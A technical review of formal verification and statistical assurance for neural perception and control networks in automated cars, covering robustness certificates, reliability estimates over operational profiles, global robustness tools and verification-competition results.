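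The argument for putting effort into data and tests is based on how perception fails. A verifier cannot check most of the concerns on KI Absicherung's list, but engineers can measure many of them with well-chosen images. However, test results also do not fully show that a system meets its safety requirements. safe.trAIn (2025), a German project on driverless trains, likewise describes matching safety requirements with evidence from machine learning as a challenge.

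Formal evidence is easier to obtain for the code around the network than for the network itself. Khlaaf and Ryan ran Polyspace Bug Finder, a commercial static analysis tool, on the code of YOLO, a widely used object detector. They found memory leaks and unchecked memory operations that could make the program load wrong but plausible weights. In a live video demo, two parts of the code could access the same image at once, which might corrupt it before the network processes it. Image tests could easily miss such faults if they occur only occasionally, and static analysis doesn't need a definition of a pedestrian to find them.

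For a car with both kinds of network, it makes the most sense to prove rules for the motion predictor, since 84 measured quantities can express them, and to spend most of the pedestrian detector's budget on data and tests. The predictor's proof then depends on how often the detector and the other sensors report the surrounding traffic correctly, so perception tests have to measure that rate in the situations the proof covers.

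## Why does a robustness proof rarely establish a vehicle safety goal?

A safety goal describes how a car must behave on the road, but a robustness proof covers only a network's response to one image and slight variations of it. To use such proofs as evidence for the goal, engineers have to translate it into requirements on individual images, and almost every step of that translation leaves out part of the goal.

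### From the goal to one image

A safety goal might be that "the car shall not hit a pedestrian it could have avoided". Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), and its brakes respond 0.5 seconds after the decision to brake and then slow it at 6 m/s². The car travels 6.9 metres during the delay and 13.9² / (2 × 6) = 16.1 metres while braking, so it needs about 23 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, braking cannot prevent the collision, and the goal does not apply.

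The car must therefore decide to brake while the pedestrian is still 23 metres away. Suppose that a tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame, accepts a pedestrian once the detector has reported that pedestrian in three of the last five frames. At ten frames per second, the car moves 1.4 metres between frames and 5.6 metres from the first of the five to the last, so the earliest frame that can count towards the decision is taken about 29 metres from the pedestrian.

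| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Do not hit a pedestrian the car could have avoided |
| Braking | Start braking at least 23 m before the pedestrian |
| Detector and tracker | Report the pedestrian in three of the five frames between 29 m and 23 m |
| One frame | Report the pedestrian in this image |
| Certificate | Keep the label of this image if no pixel changes by more than ε |

The certificate may not cover even the next frame. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.7 metres tall is about 60 pixels high at 29 metres and grows by three pixels when the car moves 1.4 metres closer. If the person wears a dark coat (brightness 0.2) in front of a light wall (0.8), some pixels at the edge of the coat change by 0.6. A proof for ε = 0.01 does not cover the new frame. A proof for ε = 0.6 would, but no useful network could be verified over so large a set, as the haze example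 showed.

### A stable wrong answer

A robustness certificate proves that the network's label for x₀ stays the same throughout the certified region, whether or not that label is correct. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) still defines local robustness this way. A detector can therefore have a valid certificate at an input where it misses the pedestrian at 29 metres.

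Engineers can close this gap for labels by first comparing the network's answer with a person's. Measurements are harder to check this way. Borg and colleagues require SMIRK to place a pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position, but a person can't read that position off a photograph. A simulator provides the exact position, but on a real road the reference has to come from another sensor, which has its own errors. If that reference is off by 30 cm, a proof that the network stays within 50 cm of it allows an error of up to 80 cm.

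### Pixel distance and real changes

A per-pixel limit allows each pixel to change independently, but only slightly. Real changes are large and coordinated. Rain blurs and brightens whole regions, a parked car hides a pedestrian's legs, and a person bending down changes hundreds of pixels at once. Raising the limit, ε, does not help, because a set large enough to contain a night-time image also contains images that no camera can form, as Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) point out in *Testing Between the Test Cases*.

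Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend the pixel limit as a minimal requirement for security-critical uses. They also argue that certification ends the cycle in which researchers publish a defence and attackers break it. This is a good reason to want certificates against deliberate attacks, which ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 leave to a separate security standard. The case for certificates is weaker without an attacker, because ordinary camera noise will hardly ever produce the particular combination of tiny changes that fools a network.

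### Proofs about fog, camera motion and generated images

Researchers have replaced the pixel limit with an image model, a function that generates an image from a few parameters, such as fog density. The proof then covers every value of those parameters. DeepCert's haze formula is a simple example, and more recent work goes further.

**Blended weather.** Ghalan and colleagues trained four small networks to steer a simulated car from camera images. For each position on the road, they rendered the view in clear weather and again in fog, at night or in low sun. They then defined all the strengths in between as a blend:

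x(s) = x_clear + s (x_condition − x_clear), with s between 0 and 1

The verifier bounds the steering error over all values of s. Ghalan and colleagues derive the acceptable error from the room in the lane, 0.67 metres on each side of the car. A constant steering error Δδ moves a car with speed v and wheelbase L sideways by v²T²Δδ / (2L) in T seconds, which gives a tolerance of about 0.8 degrees at 20 miles per hour.

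The proofs identified, without any driving tests in those conditions, where networks trained only on clear weather would fail. They also gave preliminary evidence of failures at intermediate strengths of a condition, which tests at only the weakest and strongest levels would miss. On one road, the calculation covered 133 camera positions in minutes.

The step from single frames to lane keeping is partly empirical, however. Ghalan and colleagues fitted T, the duration of a steering error, to simulated drives on one road and then reused it on the other. Their proofs also assume that the simulator renders fog and darkness correctly and that half-strength night looks like the average of a day image and a night image.

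That kind of assumption can fail without anyone noticing. Ghalan and colleagues first tried a standard formula for fog. It reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well (R² = 0.85), but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. Simulated fog can therefore look right to a person and still be the wrong test for a network. The researchers could not represent rain at all, because the simulator draws it with a random element.

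*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) proves properties over camera movements. When a camera views a flat surface from two places, an exact formula called a homography maps one image to the other. The method derives bounds on each pixel from this formula and passes them to a verifier.

The tests covered rotations of up to 5 degrees and movements of up to 1 metre, one direction at a time. For traffic signs, the verifier certified none of the images, and 178 attempts ran out of time. For a classifier that reports whether a runway is visible, it certified 16% of images for movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. These results don't show that either network is unsafe, because an uncertified case may be a timeout, but they provide almost no evidence of safety.

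The formula requires a camera with known lens distortion and a flat object with nothing in front of it, such as a stop sign. If the camera only rotates, for example when the car's nose dips under braking, the formula holds for any scene. It does not hold for a pedestrian when the car drives forward, and the 1.4 metres the car travels between frames is already more than the largest movement tested.

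*Abstract Rendering* (2025) removes the need for flat objects. It bounds every image a camera could take from a continuous range of positions in a 3D scene. The scene is made of Gaussian splats, which are small soft-edged blobs that software fits to photographs, so the guarantee depends on how accurately the blobs reproduce the real scene.

**Image generators.** In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) took their image model from a second network. This was an autoencoder, trained to compress an 80 × 64 grey image into eight numbers and reconstruct the image from them. They attached the half that reconstructs images to a steering network, so the verifier had to search over eight numbers instead of 5,120 pixels.

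Parameshwaran and Wang's properties require, for example, that the network steer right for every image in the "right turn" region of the eight-number space. The verifier proved all five properties for both steering networks on clean images, each in under a second. When brightness varied between 50% and 150%, the larger network failed two of the five, including one of the two they class as safety properties.

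These proofs cover only the images that the generator can draw. Parameshwaran and Wang assume that replacing a real image with its redrawn version barely changes the steering command, and they aim for a difference of about 1%. They can measure this only on images they have. Their formal definition also sorts images by the steering network's own output, rather than by the commands they recorded from the simulator's autopilot, so these proofs could also miss a steering command that is stable but wrong.

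A failed proof is also harder to interpret because, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), engineers have to examine the counterexample to find out whether the network or the generator caused the failure. A successful proof produces no counterexample, so it doesn't prompt them to check the generator. If the generator never learned to generate images of a child in an unusual coat, the proof does not cover that child.

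### Images that nobody chose

Each certificate applies to a selected image, and certifying every image is impossible. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves this for any classifier on real-valued inputs that uses more than one label. If a picture of a pedestrian gradually changes into a picture of an empty road, the label must switch at some point. An image at that point has neighbours within ε that get a different label, however small ε is.

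The proof comes with an example of how sampling can mislead. A small classifier is robust at all its training points for every ε below about 0.0054, but an input between those points fails for every ε.

Even a perfect detector would have a decision boundary, since it has to distinguish pedestrians from empty roads. For safety, it matters whether that boundary runs through images a car's camera will capture, such as one of a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk. Certificates for selected images do not show this by themselves, even if a later argument combines many of them into a broader claim.

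### From missed frames to a collision

In 2018 an automated Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) reports that several sensors had detected her, but the software could not predict her path because it classified her first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. The label in each frame could still have had a valid robustness certificate.

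One of SMIRK's requirements is that, in 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in at most one frame. A certificate for a single frame cannot show that the detector meets this requirement.

In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) worked out how missed frames lead to a crash. Their car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h and detects it with a laser scanner at ten frames per second. The tracker drops the vehicle only after nine missed frames in a row. They found by simulation and physical calculation that the shortest dangerous interruption of braking is 0.48 seconds, or five frames. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames.

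An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If p is the probability of missing the vehicle in one frame, and misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses is:

Σ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 14 to 55

The detector missed the vehicle ahead in about 5% of test frames. After allowing for sampling error, Salay and colleagues used miss rates of 6.7% for ordinary scenes and 11% for crowded ones, which gives an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of a crash per approach to a stopped vehicle. Nearly all of this comes from crowded scenes, mainly because only 67 test frames were crowded. The bound is deliberately cautious, but it is far too weak for a real car, because with one stopped vehicle every 500 metres, as they assume, it would allow about one crash in 125 hours of driving.

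Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption could also make the bound too low, because the detector may miss an unusual car in every frame, as it may with the stop sign with graffiti. If 1 in 1,000 stopped cars were of a kind the detector always missed, the probability of 14 misses would be at least 1 in 1,000, ten times their figure.

The calculation also gives a target for proofs, which is to guarantee detection in 42 of the 55 frames. At most 13 frames could then be missed, ruling out 14 misses. But the guarantee would cover only that recorded approach and whatever variations the proof included.

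### Harmless errors and fatal ones

Researchers usually report the share of test images that a verifier has certified. If a verifier certifies 950 of 1,000 images, the reported figure is 95% whether the other 50 show pedestrians on a distant pavement or every pedestrian who is close and in the car's path.

Ordinary accuracy measures have the same weakness. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) finds that existing measures do not account for how critical each object is. In *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Fan, Lane and colleagues retrained perception networks with scores that reflected the safety of the whole system. In simulation, these networks led to safer behaviour than networks trained in the usual way.

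This gap is probably the easiest to close, because the mathematics does not require engineers to treat all images equally. Salay and colleagues count only failures to detect the vehicle directly ahead. A developer could choose images for certification in the same way, starting with those that show pedestrians in the car's path 23 to 29 metres away.

A robustness proof does not cover some dangerous failures, such as slow processing, which Pavlitska and colleagues list among their five weaknesses of perception networks. In the example, each extra 0.1 seconds of delay adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance, even if every label is correct.

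### BMW's statistical argument

Werling and colleagues give an example requirement for pedestrians (a range of 50 metres and an error of at most one metre) and state that current perception systems cannot meet it "with probability 1". BMW's framework for its Level 3 system therefore estimates how much harm the violations cause, rather than checking whether the requirement always holds.

The estimate needs a limit. In a simplified example, Werling and colleagues take 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours of manual driving, which is 1.5 per 10 million hours. The automated system must cause fewer, by some safety factor. Engineers then divide this budget among hazardous scenarios. For brief events, such as a pedestrian entering the lane, they calculate:

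injury rate = rate of the scenario × probability that the system fails × probability of a collision × probability of an injury

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pedestrian enters the lane once in 100,000 hours, half of the failures to detect the pedestrian lead to a collision, and one collision in ten causes a severe injury. If the budget for this scenario is one severe injury in a billion hours, the system can fail in at most one encounter out of 500. This calculation turns the requirement "shall detect" into a failure probability that engineers can test.

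Redundancy makes the test feasible. Werling and colleagues describe a car with three sensors that brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the first sensor misses no pedestrians, the second misses one and the third misses two. They estimate the failure probabilities as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, which avoids treating the first sensor as perfect. If the failures are independent, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing only the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate.

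The assumption that sensors fail independently is again the weak point. If fog made two sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, the failure probability would be about nine times higher. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, and their framework includes a separate step for dependent failures.

The full framework replaces the simple formula with simulation. Engineers measure how detection errors vary with conditions such as weather and traffic, then simulate randomly drawn scenarios and errors and count the resulting injuries. A sensitivity analysis shows where they need a better system and where they need more data. After release, BMW monitors the cars and can turn off the function on particular stretches of road.

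### Where a proof fits in a statistical argument

The BMW approach can still use proofs, most clearly for the conventional software. The calculation for three sensors assumes that the car always brakes when two of them report a pedestrian. That rule is completely specified and takes a few lines of code, so formal verification can prove that the code follows it for every input. ISO 26262 still applies to this software in BMW's framework.

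For the networks, proofs can help engineers choose which data to collect for statistical testing. If a verifier finds that steering is worst at 40% fog, they can collect data at that strength, not only in clear air and dense fog. A counterexample can also rule out a network before anyone spends money on test drives.

It is hard to lower the estimated failure rate with a certificate. Suppose a proof guarantees correct detection for every image in some set, and a share q of the images in use falls in that set. The failure rate per image is then at most 1 − q, even if the network fails on every image outside the set. The proof does not provide q, so engineers have to estimate it from driving data.

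A proof that limits each pixel's change to 0.01 covers almost no real images, because a new photograph almost never matches a stored one that closely at every pixel. Modelling fog or camera motion gives a larger set of images, but real images lie near that set rather than in it, since no image model is exact. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) notes that realistic sensors are hard to model under environmental disturbances. It represents perception by probabilities instead, so that a verifier can analyse the rest of the system. The proof then assumes the measured error rate, so the guarantee holds only while the car drives in the conditions where engineers measured that rate.

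## Can many local proofs be combined into a claim about the operational design domain?

Many local proofs can in principle be combined into a claim about the operational design domain if engineers know how often the car will encounter the inputs each proof covers. Nobody can yet measure this frequency well enough for camera images.

The most developed proposal comes from the University of Liverpool and its partners. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, divide all possible inputs into small cells and assess the network in each one. They then weight the results by the operational profile, the probability distribution of inputs in use. Let pᵢ be the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ the probability that the network misclassifies an input from that cell. Then:

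failure probability = Σ pᵢ λᵢ

This equation holds for any network and any division into cells. The hard part is finding the numbers.

### Choosing the cells and filling in the numbers

Zhao and colleagues demonstrate the method on a challenge that Siemens Mobility set. Each input is a point in a unit square with one of two labels, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The task is to bound the probability that a trained network mislabels the next random point.

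Each cell must be small enough for all its inputs to share one correct label. Zhao and colleagues assume that real inputs from different classes always differ by some minimum amount. They estimated this minimum at 0.004013 from the distances between differently labelled points, so they made the cells 0.004 wide, which gives 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells. The assumption is harder to accept for pedestrians, because someone walking behind a parked van disappears from view gradually.

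They then fill in three things for each cell:

- **The correct label.** Any labelled data point in the cell supplies it. If the cell is empty, the network labels random points from it and the majority wins. If a cell contains points with different labels, they set λᵢ to 1.
- **The weight pᵢ.** Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump on every data point and adds the bumps up. The height of the result at the cell's centre, times the cell's area, gives pᵢ.
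- **The failure probability λᵢ.** They run the network on random points in the cell and count the errors.

A formal proof can replace the random points. If a verifier proves the network correct on part of a cell, engineers can cautiously count the rest as failures. (The papers set λᵢ to the proved share, but they must mean the unproved share.)

λᵢ compares the network's output with the correct label, so a stable wrong answer counts as a failure, unlike in an ordinary robustness certificate. The exception is an empty cell, where the network's own predictions supply the reference label. If the network mislabels the entire cell, the cell still gets a perfect score.

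### What the experiments found

Zhao and colleagues also tried two standard image collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10:

| Data | Error on test set | Average λᵢ, unweighted | Σ pᵢ λᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.8% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST | 2.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 23.8% | 23.4% |

For the image networks, the estimates are higher than the test error because the method also includes altered copies of the images. The cell weights matter most for MNIST, where the network does much better in cells that are common in the data.

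The result for the square is less convincing. If the test points come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, the test error directly estimates the same quantity, and it is almost four times higher. The voting rule for empty cells may explain part of the gap. The stated 97.5% upper bound, 0.4899%, also looks wrong. It equals the mean plus 1.96 times the reported variance, but the formula uses the square root of the variance. If the reported figures are variances, the bound should be about 0.88%.

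*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to robots. They found that adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, lowered the estimated failure probability on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a simulated underwater vehicle. On a ground robot that recognises five traffic signs, it also cut the detector's mean average precision from 0.98 to 0.81. They warn that such a large loss can make the network less reliable overall. Counting certified images alone could have missed this.

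### The cost of unexamined inputs

Suppose engineers have certified cells that cover 90% of the inputs in use, with the correct label in each. Tests show that the network fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs from another 9%. Nobody has examined the last 1%, so the engineers have to assume the network always fails there.

| Share of inputs in use | Failure probability | Contribution to the bound |
|---|---|---|
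| 90%, certified | 0 | 0 |
| 9%, tested | 0.001 | 0.00009 |
| 1%, unexamined | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total | | 0.01009 |

The unexamined 1% accounts for 99% of the bound, so engineers can lower the bound far more by finding rare inputs than by proving more about common ones. Halving the unexamined share would nearly halve the bound, while certifying the tested 9% as well would lower it by less than 1%.

Zhao and colleagues also mention giving the unexamined cells the average failure rate of the examined ones, which would lower the total to about 0.00009. But this assumes that networks handle rare inputs as well as common ones, which is often false.

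If the target is one failure in a million images, the unexamined share must itself be below one in a million. To show this, engineers can draw random images from use and check that each one falls in a certified cell. If a share p of all images falls outside, the probability that n independent images all fall inside is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence this must be at most 0.05, so:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

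For p = 1 in a million, that takes about three million images without a single exception.

Testing the network directly requires the same number of images with no failures, so the proofs don't reduce the number of images needed. They do reduce the labeling work, because a computer can check whether an image falls in a certified cell, while a test needs the correct answer for every image. Engineers can also reuse the images after retraining, although they must redo the proofs.

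The samples must be independent, but consecutive video frames are nearly identical. At ten frames per second, a camera records three million frames in 83 hours. If only one frame every ten seconds counts as independent, collecting three million independent frames takes about 8,300 hours. Werling and colleagues call the attempt to prove a car safe by field testing alone the "approval trap", and certificates do not remove this problem.

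### Why the number of cells explodes

Each additional input multiplies the number of cells. With 250 divisions per input, two inputs give 62,500 cells and ten give about 10²⁴. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so even two divisions per pixel would give 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) cells.

Dong and colleagues note that most of these cells will stay empty because few combinations of pixels look like anything real. They therefore use an autoencoder to compress each image into a few numbers, estimate the operational profile from those, and examine a random sample of the neighbourhoods around collected images. This makes the calculation feasible, but the result describes only the neighbourhoods of images already collected. The compression does not reduce the number of cells, because the network's errors must still be measured on pixels.

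In high dimensions, a proof that covers only part of a cell is also almost useless in this model. Dong and colleagues use a radius of 0.3 per pixel for MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels. If a verifier proves the network correct out to 99% of that radius, the proved region contains only 0.99⁷⁸⁴ of the cell's volume, or about 0.04%. The model assumes inputs are spread evenly over the cell, so engineers would have to set λᵢ to 99.96%, even if the network never fails in the cell. In their experiments, Dong and colleagues estimate λᵢ by sampling instead.

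### Uncertainty about the operational profile

The weights come from data that Zhao and colleagues assume represents real use. They admit this may be false, because developers often balance training data so that the network learns rare classes as well as common ones. If half the training images show pedestrians but only one image in 50 does on the road, the weights will be badly wrong. In the worked example, the bound triples if the unexamined share is really 3%.

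How a car is used also changes after release, for example when the manufacturer starts selling it in a snowier country. Dong and colleagues suggest re-estimating the profile from data recorded in operation and watching for sudden changes. Re-estimation is practical because the weights can be estimated from unlabelled data. They treat the estimates for different cells as independent, which they concede is hard to justify.

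Engineers could choose much larger cells, defined by road conditions. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) divides the conditions for an automated parking system into measurable ranges: five of fog, five of ambient light, three each of rain, snow and speed, and two of vehicle lighting. These make 1,350 combinations, some of them impossible. Weather records and driving data could supply the weights for such cells.

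A cell such as "moderate rain at twilight, below 31 km/h" has a measurable weight, but it contains images with and without pedestrians, so it has no single correct label and a verifier cannot prove anything useful about it. Nobody can measure the weights of cells small enough for useful proofs. This conflict is the main obstacle to combining local proofs into a claim about the operational design domain.

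### The space between test images

Certifying a network at 10,000 test images proves nothing about images outside the certified regions. Extending the proof to every input also requires samples dense enough that every input lies near one of them, and a limit on how fast the network's output can change between samples.

*Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) describes how to do this for a controller. The original controller chooses each action by predicting the near future and solving an optimisation problem, and a network learns to imitate it. The researchers choose samples so that every state in the region lies within a distance η of one. They also bound the Lipschitz constants of the controller and the network. A Lipschitz constant L means that the output changes by at most L times the change in the input. If the error at the samples is at most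 e, the error anywhere in the region is at most:

e + (L_controller + L_network) η

For example, if the error at the samples is 0.01, both constants are 2 and the distance is 0.005, the error is at most 0.03 everywhere. If every input ranges from 0 to 1, a grid this fine needs 100 values of each input. Two inputs then require 10,000 samples and six require 10¹², so the method suits controllers with few inputs but not networks that process camera images.

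### Proofs about all inputs at once

Global robustness needs neither the cells nor their weights. A network is globally robust if no two inputs within a distance ε of each other get different labels. Since no network with more than one label is robust at its class boundaries, *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) lets the network abstain there. Any label it gives is then certified as stable at the moment of use. The car has to run this certification check itself. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found that earlier implementations could certify outputs that were not robust. They wrote and formally verified a replacement.

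*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) introduces another version, which requires stability only where the network's confidence score is high. This is harder to verify than local robustness because neither input is fixed, so the verifier has to compare two runs of the network. The paper's method scaled to networks with about 15 ReLUs.

*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) presents a much faster tool called TwoSafe. It tracks bounds for two runs of the network together with a separate bound on their difference, which is tighter than subtracting one run's bounds from the other's. When the result is inconclusive, the tool splits the input region into two slightly overlapping parts, so that it doesn't miss pairs with one input on each side of the cut.

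Athavale and colleagues also relaxed the property, so that two nearby inputs may get different labels unless the network is confident about both. With a limit of two hours per proof, TwoSafe got these results:

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Lowest confidence level proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classifier for CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | 58 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.9 hours |
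| Activity recognition from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 11 seconds |
| Activity recognition from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 11 seconds |

The activity network was quick to verify, probably because its developers trained it with a technique that makes verification easier. The tool found a counterexample for ε = 0.01 and a confidence level of 0.6.

Unlike the cell model, these proofs need no operational profile, which is an advantage. However, a change of 0.001 is tiny when inputs range from −1 to 1, and the networks are far smaller than a pedestrian detector. The property also covers only stability, so a network can satisfy it and still be wrong with high confidence. It also relies on the network's own confidence scores, and KI Absicherung listed the unreliability of such scores among its safety concerns.

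### Measuring how often a property fails

Quantitative verification estimates the share of inputs that violate a property instead of proving that there are none. Accepting a small share of violations makes it possible to certify larger perturbations. *PROVEN* (2018) assumed that each pixel changes randomly and independently. For an MNIST network, it certified changes of 0.037 per pixel with 99.99% probability, compared with 0.026 for the worst case.

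If one input in a million fails, plain random sampling needs millions of samples to find a few failures. Dong and colleagues use multilevel splitting, which divides the rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, the method can estimate how often an input comes within some margin of failure, then how often such inputs come closer still. Six steps with a probability of 0.1 each multiply to one in a million, and a thousand samples might be enough for each step. The result is still an estimate and does not exclude a cluster of failures that the samples missed.

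Such estimates usually apply to inputs near one image. In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) object that common definitions add tolerance levels that are hard to justify and interpret. They propose a single measure for the whole data distribution, called tower robustness, and estimate it with a hypothesis test.

The method in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also covers the whole distribution, but the number of samples it needs grows with 1/ε², where ε here is the permitted error of the estimate. Under the standard inequality behind this result, an estimate at 95% confidence takes about 18,000 samples to be within 1% and about 1.8 trillion to be within one in a million, compared with three million for the simple test without failures.

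Statistical methods work on large networks. *PROSAC* (2025) gives statistical guarantees for vision transformers and ResNets, two families of large image classifiers. Each guarantee applies only to a particular kind of attack, not to other attacks or bad weather.

Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, come closest to combining local proofs with sampling. They draw independent inputs from the data distribution and record the network's confidence on each input and its distance to the nearest input with a different label. The distance can come from a formal verifier or, less reliably, from an attack. If no sampled input has both high confidence and a small distance, they conclude that such inputs are rare.

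The guarantee involves only these two quantities, so a network with two inputs needs as many samples as one with a million pixels. The number depends on the share of confident but fragile inputs that engineers will tolerate and on how certain they want to be of the result. By Blohm and colleagues' formula, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of inputs are confident and fragile takes about 6,300 samples. For a limit of one in a million, it takes about 120 million. The simple test needs only 299 and three million samples, but engineers must fix the thresholds for network confidence and distance beforehand. Blohm and colleagues' guarantee holds for all combinations of thresholds at once, so engineers can choose them after seeing the results.

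A verifier that takes one second per input could check 6,300 inputs in under two hours, but 120 million would take almost four years on one machine. Attacks are faster, but a failed attack does not prove that no fragile point exists. The method avoids the problem of too many cells, but it still depends on the operational profile because it needs independent samples from real use. It also measures stability rather than correctness.

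### Which guarantees are achievable?

Cheng, who led the 2017 proof about the motion predictor, later argued with colleagues for statistical guarantees. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, consider it infeasible in practice to guarantee that a system never fails, because its environment is too uncertain. Ordinary software can sometimes be free of faults, but in neural networks failures are too easy to find. The guarantee they consider achievable has this form:

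P(err ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

This means that, with confidence above 1 − δ, the probability of error is at most ε.

They do not expect a network to reach such a guarantee alone, so they add a runtime monitor, a program that checks every input and rejects doubtful ones. The monitor groups recorded inputs by similarity, using the network's internal values, and draws a box around each group. The network's answer is used only if the new input falls in a box where the network has performed well. The monitor must also accept enough inputs to be useful, since rejecting everything would be perfectly safe.

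In the worked example, a monitor that recognised the unexamined 1% would reduce the bound on undetected failures from 0.0101 to 0.00009. But at ten frames per second, the car would have to do without the network's output about once every ten seconds.

Bensalem and colleagues' proposal needs two statistical results, one for the error rate inside each box and one for the probability that a future input falls in any of the boxes. They leave combining the two to future work. One difficulty is the number of boxes, since with 1,000 boxes and 95% confidence in each, up to 50 of the error bounds could be wrong on average. Engineers can allow for this by requiring much higher confidence in each box. To keep the chance that any bound is wrong at 5%, they would need about 3.3 times as many samples per box, if the samples show no failures.

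Bensalem and colleagues point out that an overall failure rate for the network is enough only if the network's failures are unrelated to those of other components. If a shared cause such as fog links them, the safety argument needs an error bound for the car's current input, which an average over the operational design domain cannot provide.

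## Can verification reach the networks that cars use for perception?

Verifiers can prove robustness for small detectors on tiny images, but not for the full-size detectors, multi-camera transformers and lidar networks that cars use. The size of the input, the amount of change a proof must cover and the kinds of layer limit verification at least as much as the number of weights does.

### The size of the problem

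An 8-megapixel front camera takes colour images of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, or about 25 million numbers each. Developers usually shrink the image before passing it to the network, but even a 640 by 640 pixel image contains 1.2 million numbers. YOLOv3, the 2018 version of the YOLO detector, has about 62 million parameters, which are the weights and other numbers learned in training.

Many newer systems use a transformer, a type of network that compares every part of its input with every other part, to combine images from several cameras into one map of the surroundings. Some also use lidar, a laser scanner that records distances as a cloud of points. A proof about such a system would have to cover simultaneous changes in the inputs from all its sensors.

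### What the verification competition shows

α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 of 2,400 possible points in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 and all 600 in the extended track. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University wrote in two months with an AI coding tool, came second in both, and the French tool PyRAT came third. Ladner and colleagues report these results for α,β-CROWN on the image benchmarks closest to automotive perception:

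| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Permitted change | Cases | Proved | Counterexample found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 1 to 15 grey levels per pixel | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| YOLO detector | Unclear | 8,112 | Small noise | 72 | 66 | 0 |
| CCTSDB-YOLO detector | 100,000 | 2 | Two numbers | 39 | 11 | 28 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | Not described | 6 | 0 | 6 |
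| VGG16 classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | From one pixel to all | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 1 grey level per pixel | 200 | 123 | 0 |

The traffic-sign networks are classifiers that store nearly all their weights as +1 or −1, which suits cheap hardware. The most accurate one labels 96% of German test images correctly. No tool proved any of the 45 cases within the eight-minute limit per case. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 cases and left nine undecided, so a better verifier could have proved at most those nine.

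The YOLO benchmark looks more encouraging. The α,β-CROWN team replaced the front part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network and used images of 52 by 52 pixels. The network divides each image into 13 by 13 cells and proposes five boxes per cell, 845 in all. A case counts as proved if at least one box still reports the same object with enough confidence, whatever the noise. Vibecheck and NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, each proved 64 of the 72 cases, almost as many as α,β-CROWN.

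This property addresses missed pedestrians but not ghost braking, because noise could create any number of false boxes without violating it. The images are also far too small for use in a car. Shrinking a camera image from 3,840 to 52 pixels across would reduce a pedestrian from 60 pixels high to less than one.

VGG16 has more than twice as many parameters as YOLOv3, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 cases. In some of them only one pixel can change, which leaves most of the network's internal values almost fixed. In CCTSDB-YOLO only two numbers can vary, and four tools solved every case. In the Collins Aerospace benchmark, whose input is as large as a 640 by 640 colour image, four tools found a counterexample in every case. This shows that tools can find a bad input at that size, but gives no evidence that they can prove there are none.

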